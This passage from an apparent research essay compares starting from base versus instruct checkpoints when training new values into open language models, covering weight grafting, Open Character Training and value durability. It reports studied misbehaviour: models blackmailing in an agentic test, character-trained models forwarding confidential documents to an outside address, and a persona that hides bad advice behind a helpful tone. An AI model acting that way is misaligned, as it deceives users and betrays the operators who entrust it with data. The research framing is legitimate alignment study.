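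The comparison is a little unfair to the instruct model. The researchers trained the base model, before post-training, on the documents mixed with an equal amount of web text, which probably limits damage, but they seem to have trained the instruct model on the documents alone. A high expression score also isn't purely good, because the grading favors answers that go beyond what a typical assistant would say. A model might therefore score well by bringing up animals where that is unwelcome.

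Grafting worked better on a model with full commercial post-training than it did here. Nutter and colleagues also trained Alibaba's own instruct version of Qwen3 14B on four behaviours, including concern for animals. Decisiveness fell from 65 to 33 with direct training and to 45 with grafting. The directly trained models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being a real person, compared with 25% for the grafted models and 1% for the original.

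Grafting may do less damage because it changes the model less. In Llama 3.3 70B, the grafted models scored 43 for expressing the new behaviours, against 75 for the directly trained models and 27 for the original. So the researchers ran another test with false facts and stopped the direct training once it had instilled them about as strongly as grafting had. The grafted model still scored higher on decisiveness (60 against 33) and on tests of general ability (an average of 78% against 66%). This suggests that grafting does less damage even when the change is equally strong, at least for facts.

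To find the stage at which a model becomes easy to damage, they then trained the animal welfare documents into the OLMo 3 32B base model and its SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, and added each update to the final instruct model. That model's decisiveness was 61 before any update, 63 with the update from the base model, and between 32 and 44 with the other three. Training on the SFT checkpoint was no better than training on the final one, so choosing an early post-trained checkpoint probably won't avoid the damage.

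These results favour the base model for learning from documents, but grafting had a much weaker effect when the training data were example conversations. When Nutter and colleagues trained on bad medical advice in chat format, the directly trained instruct model gave misaligned answers 15% of the time, compared with 0.13% for the grafted model. The grafted model reached 15.8% only when they multiplied the weight difference by three. They suspect a mismatch between the weights they trained and the weights to which they added the update. Anyone grafting values learned from example answers would therefore have to experiment with the multiplier.

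In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) prune a model by switching off the weights that matter least when it reads examples of a trait. They tested the base and instruct versions of Llama 2 13B, using a preference for acquiring wealth as the trait. Across four variants of the method, the base model gave the answer that fits the trait 54.5% to 66.0% of the time, and the instruct model scored 0.5 to 5 points higher with each variant. Post-training evidently hadn't removed the trait or made it harder to bring out. But the test covered one trait in an old model and involved no training, so it is only indirect evidence about training in new values.

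### Values that later training wears away

Another drawback of starting from a base model is that the group has to turn it into an assistant after adding the values, and that training can weaken them.

Nutter and colleagues measured this on released versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B that another team had trained on documents about a constitution. In one test, the model works as an agent and has an opportunity to blackmail someone:

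| Stage | Without the constitution | Constitution added before SFT | Constitution grafted on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 19% | 0% | – |
| After SFT | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

The constitution had nearly eliminated blackmail, but most of the benefit disappeared during SFT. The grafted version did far better because Nutter and colleagues didn't put it through SFT or reinforcement learning afterward. There's no reason to think its values would have lasted any longer if they had.

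In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Brazilek and Seawell (2026) report a similar problem with a value close to the running example. Training for helpfulness degraded the compassion they added in mid-training, and the loss depended on the domain.

Values added early may therefore not be deep. They may well shape how a model generalizes from later training, as Li and colleagues found, but ordinary helpfulness data can also push the model away from them. A group that starts from the base model should probably include its values in the post-training data too.

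### Open Character Training

*Open Character Training* presents the best-documented method for giving an instruct model a new character. Maiya and colleagues applied it to the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

Each persona starts from a written constitution of about ten first-person statements. The one for the humorous persona includes a willingness to tease people gently and to joke about its own mistakes. The eleven personas are sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, flourishing, loving and misaligned. Most concern manner, but three have more to do with values. The flourishing persona puts the good of humanity first, the loving one cares about all living beings, and the misaligned one hides bad advice behind a helpful tone.

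The next step is distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts in its usual style. DPO then trains it to prefer the in-character answers over its own. The prompts include the LIMA collection and new ones written to bring out each statement in the constitution.

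The last step is SFT on what the researchers call introspective data. The partly trained model writes 10,000 answers to ten prompts that ask it to reflect on itself, for example by writing a long biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Training on these 12,000 transcripts teaches it details of the character that are not in the constitution. The conversations are more varied than the reflections, which seems to keep the model from repeating itself.

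Maiya and colleagues then tested how firmly the models kept their personas by training a separate classifier to tell which of the eleven personas had written an answer. When told to break character, models given a persona through a written prompt easily dropped it. The fully trained models stayed in character better than models trained with distillation alone.

Their other test is more revealing about the old assistant. The original, untrained model answers a question first. The researchers then show this conversation to the character-trained model and ask, "Tell me more." The previous answer is a strong cue to go on as the old assistant. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines how often it finds a persona with how often it is right, and has a maximum of 1:

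| Model | After distillation | After introspective data too |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After distillation, the models often reverted to the original assistant's style. The introspective data prevented most of this, so a finished assistant can learn a new character well enough to resist a fairly strong tendency to revert. It is less clear whether the models reverted because the old character remained in their weights. Any language model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, so a model trained from the base checkpoint might lose its new character in the same way. Maiya and colleagues didn't train base models, so they couldn't make this comparison.

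Training in the new personas also reduced the models' abilities somewhat. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one. These drops are an exception to Maiya and colleagues' claim that only the misaligned persona caused notable losses. The flourishing persona is supposed to tell people hard truths, so a group with similar aims would want to check for a similar drop.

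An instruct model's default persona may also help a new trait spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small post-trained models to adopt habits such as mentioning goblins or praising users, each time under one of 15 system prompts. They then tested for the habit under other prompts. Habits spread furthest when the training prompt produced internal activity close to that of the default assistant. For Qwen3 4B, distance from the default correlated at 0.72 with how confined a habit was to its training prompt.

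A group that starts from an instruct model should train its values into the default assistant, without a special system prompt, because a value learned under an unusual role might show up only in that role. A base model has no settled default, so a group that starts there has to create one before it can rely on this approach.

### What makers of customized models choose

Developers who have their own post-training data tend to start from base models. Nous Research trained Hermes 3 from base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Ai2 did the same for Tülu 3. Ai2 had its own example answers, so it didn't need Meta's post-training, and starting from a base model let it decide what kind of assistant to build.

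Developers with a narrower aim usually start from an instruct model. Perplexity retrained R1 to change its political answers but wanted to keep its reasoning ability, which would have been expensive to recreate.

Developers often have to start from an instruct model because the base model isn't public. Alibaba withheld the base versions of the Qwen3 models behind Jinx and Intern-S1, so the Shanghai laboratory's finding that starting from an instruct model is acceptable was useful and also suited its own situation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes using SFT and then reinforcement learning on a constitution to give new characters to the smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which also have no public base versions. The resulting models answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests, and none blackmailed anyone in a simulated workplace. But two of them forwarded confidential documents to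 an outside address in cases where the original model declined. A model given a new character can evidently keep refusing harmful requests and still behave worse than the original in a situation that its training didn't cover.

Some developers combine the two approaches. *Soro* (2026) describes a chatbot for Tajik, a language with little online text. Its makers pretrained a model further on Tajik, gave it their own instruction training, and then blended its weights with those of Google's Gemma 3 instruct model. A blend of about 80% Soro and 20% Gemma did best on Tajik tests. They credit the Gemma share with recovering general abilities. For a group training a model to have unusual values, the same blending would also bring in some of the traits of Google's assistant.

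### The price of a base start

Nutter and colleagues' experiments also give a rough idea of how much capability a group loses by doing its own post-training. Alibaba's instruct version of Qwen3 14B averages 81% on tests of knowledge, scientific reasoning, instruction following and tool use. The researchers' control model, which started from the same base checkpoint and had some extra pretraining on web text followed by post-training on 200,000 examples, averages 38%. A better training recipe would narrow the gap, but 200,000 examples is already a lot for a small group to collect and check.

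The gap in consistency is just as large, with a decisiveness of 65 for Alibaba's model and 18 for the control. Whatever values the control has, its choices often contradict them. A model with the right values but such inconsistent preferences may be worse to rely on than one that consistently applies slightly wrong values.

In return, a group that starts from the base model can leave out the old developer's political positions, as far as those come from post-training, and choose its own style of answer. It also doesn't have to work against preferences that the developer trained in on purpose. These benefits are greater when the new values differ more from the old ones. A group that objects to the assistant's whole manner has more to gain than one that wants an ordinary assistant with more concern for animals, because the second group shares most of the old assistant's values and would throw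 away a great deal to change a few of them.

I think the instruct model is the better one for most groups to try first, though groups with both checkpoints can train the base model on documents. This judgment rests mainly on ability, cost and side effects, as evidence is missing on how long the new values last.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of how deeply training instills a value would use a model family such as Olmo 3, where every training stage is public. Researchers would add the same value in three ways: by training it into the base model and then doing their own post-training, by training it directly into the instruct model, and by adding it to the instruct model as a weight difference. Each version would need a control given the same training without the value.

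All three should express the value about equally strongly at the start. Otherwise a version might seem durable only because it began with a larger dose. The researchers would then train every version further on data that has nothing to do with the value, and separately on data that opposes it, and measure how much of the value remains after n examples:

R(n) = (V(n) − C(n)) / (V(0) − C(0))

where V is the score of the version with the value and C is the score of its control. Suppose a model starts at 66 and its control at 29. If further training lowers the model to 40 and leaves the control unchanged, it has kept 11 of its 37 points, or about 30%.

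If post-training is a thin layer, R should fall at about the same rate whether training starts from the base model or the instruct model. If the old assistant has a lasting character, the instruct version should lose the new value faster and drift back specifically towards the old developer's answers. Elasticity predicts that all the versions will drift towards what the base model would have said. Equal starting scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, because Lu, Tang and Cavallaro found that models with nearly the same scores can lose very different amounts of refusal in later training.

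The tests would also have to go beyond multiple-choice questions. A trained concern for animals should also appear when the model writes a farming plan or a conference menu, when it answers in a language absent from the training data, and when an earlier answer in the conversation is in the old assistant's voice. Training each version several times would show how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

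This would be far cheaper than the pretraining experiments. Nutter and colleagues have already trained four versions of Qwen3 14B that would be suitable for a small trial. The remaining step is to fine-tune each one further and see how much of the concern for animals is left.
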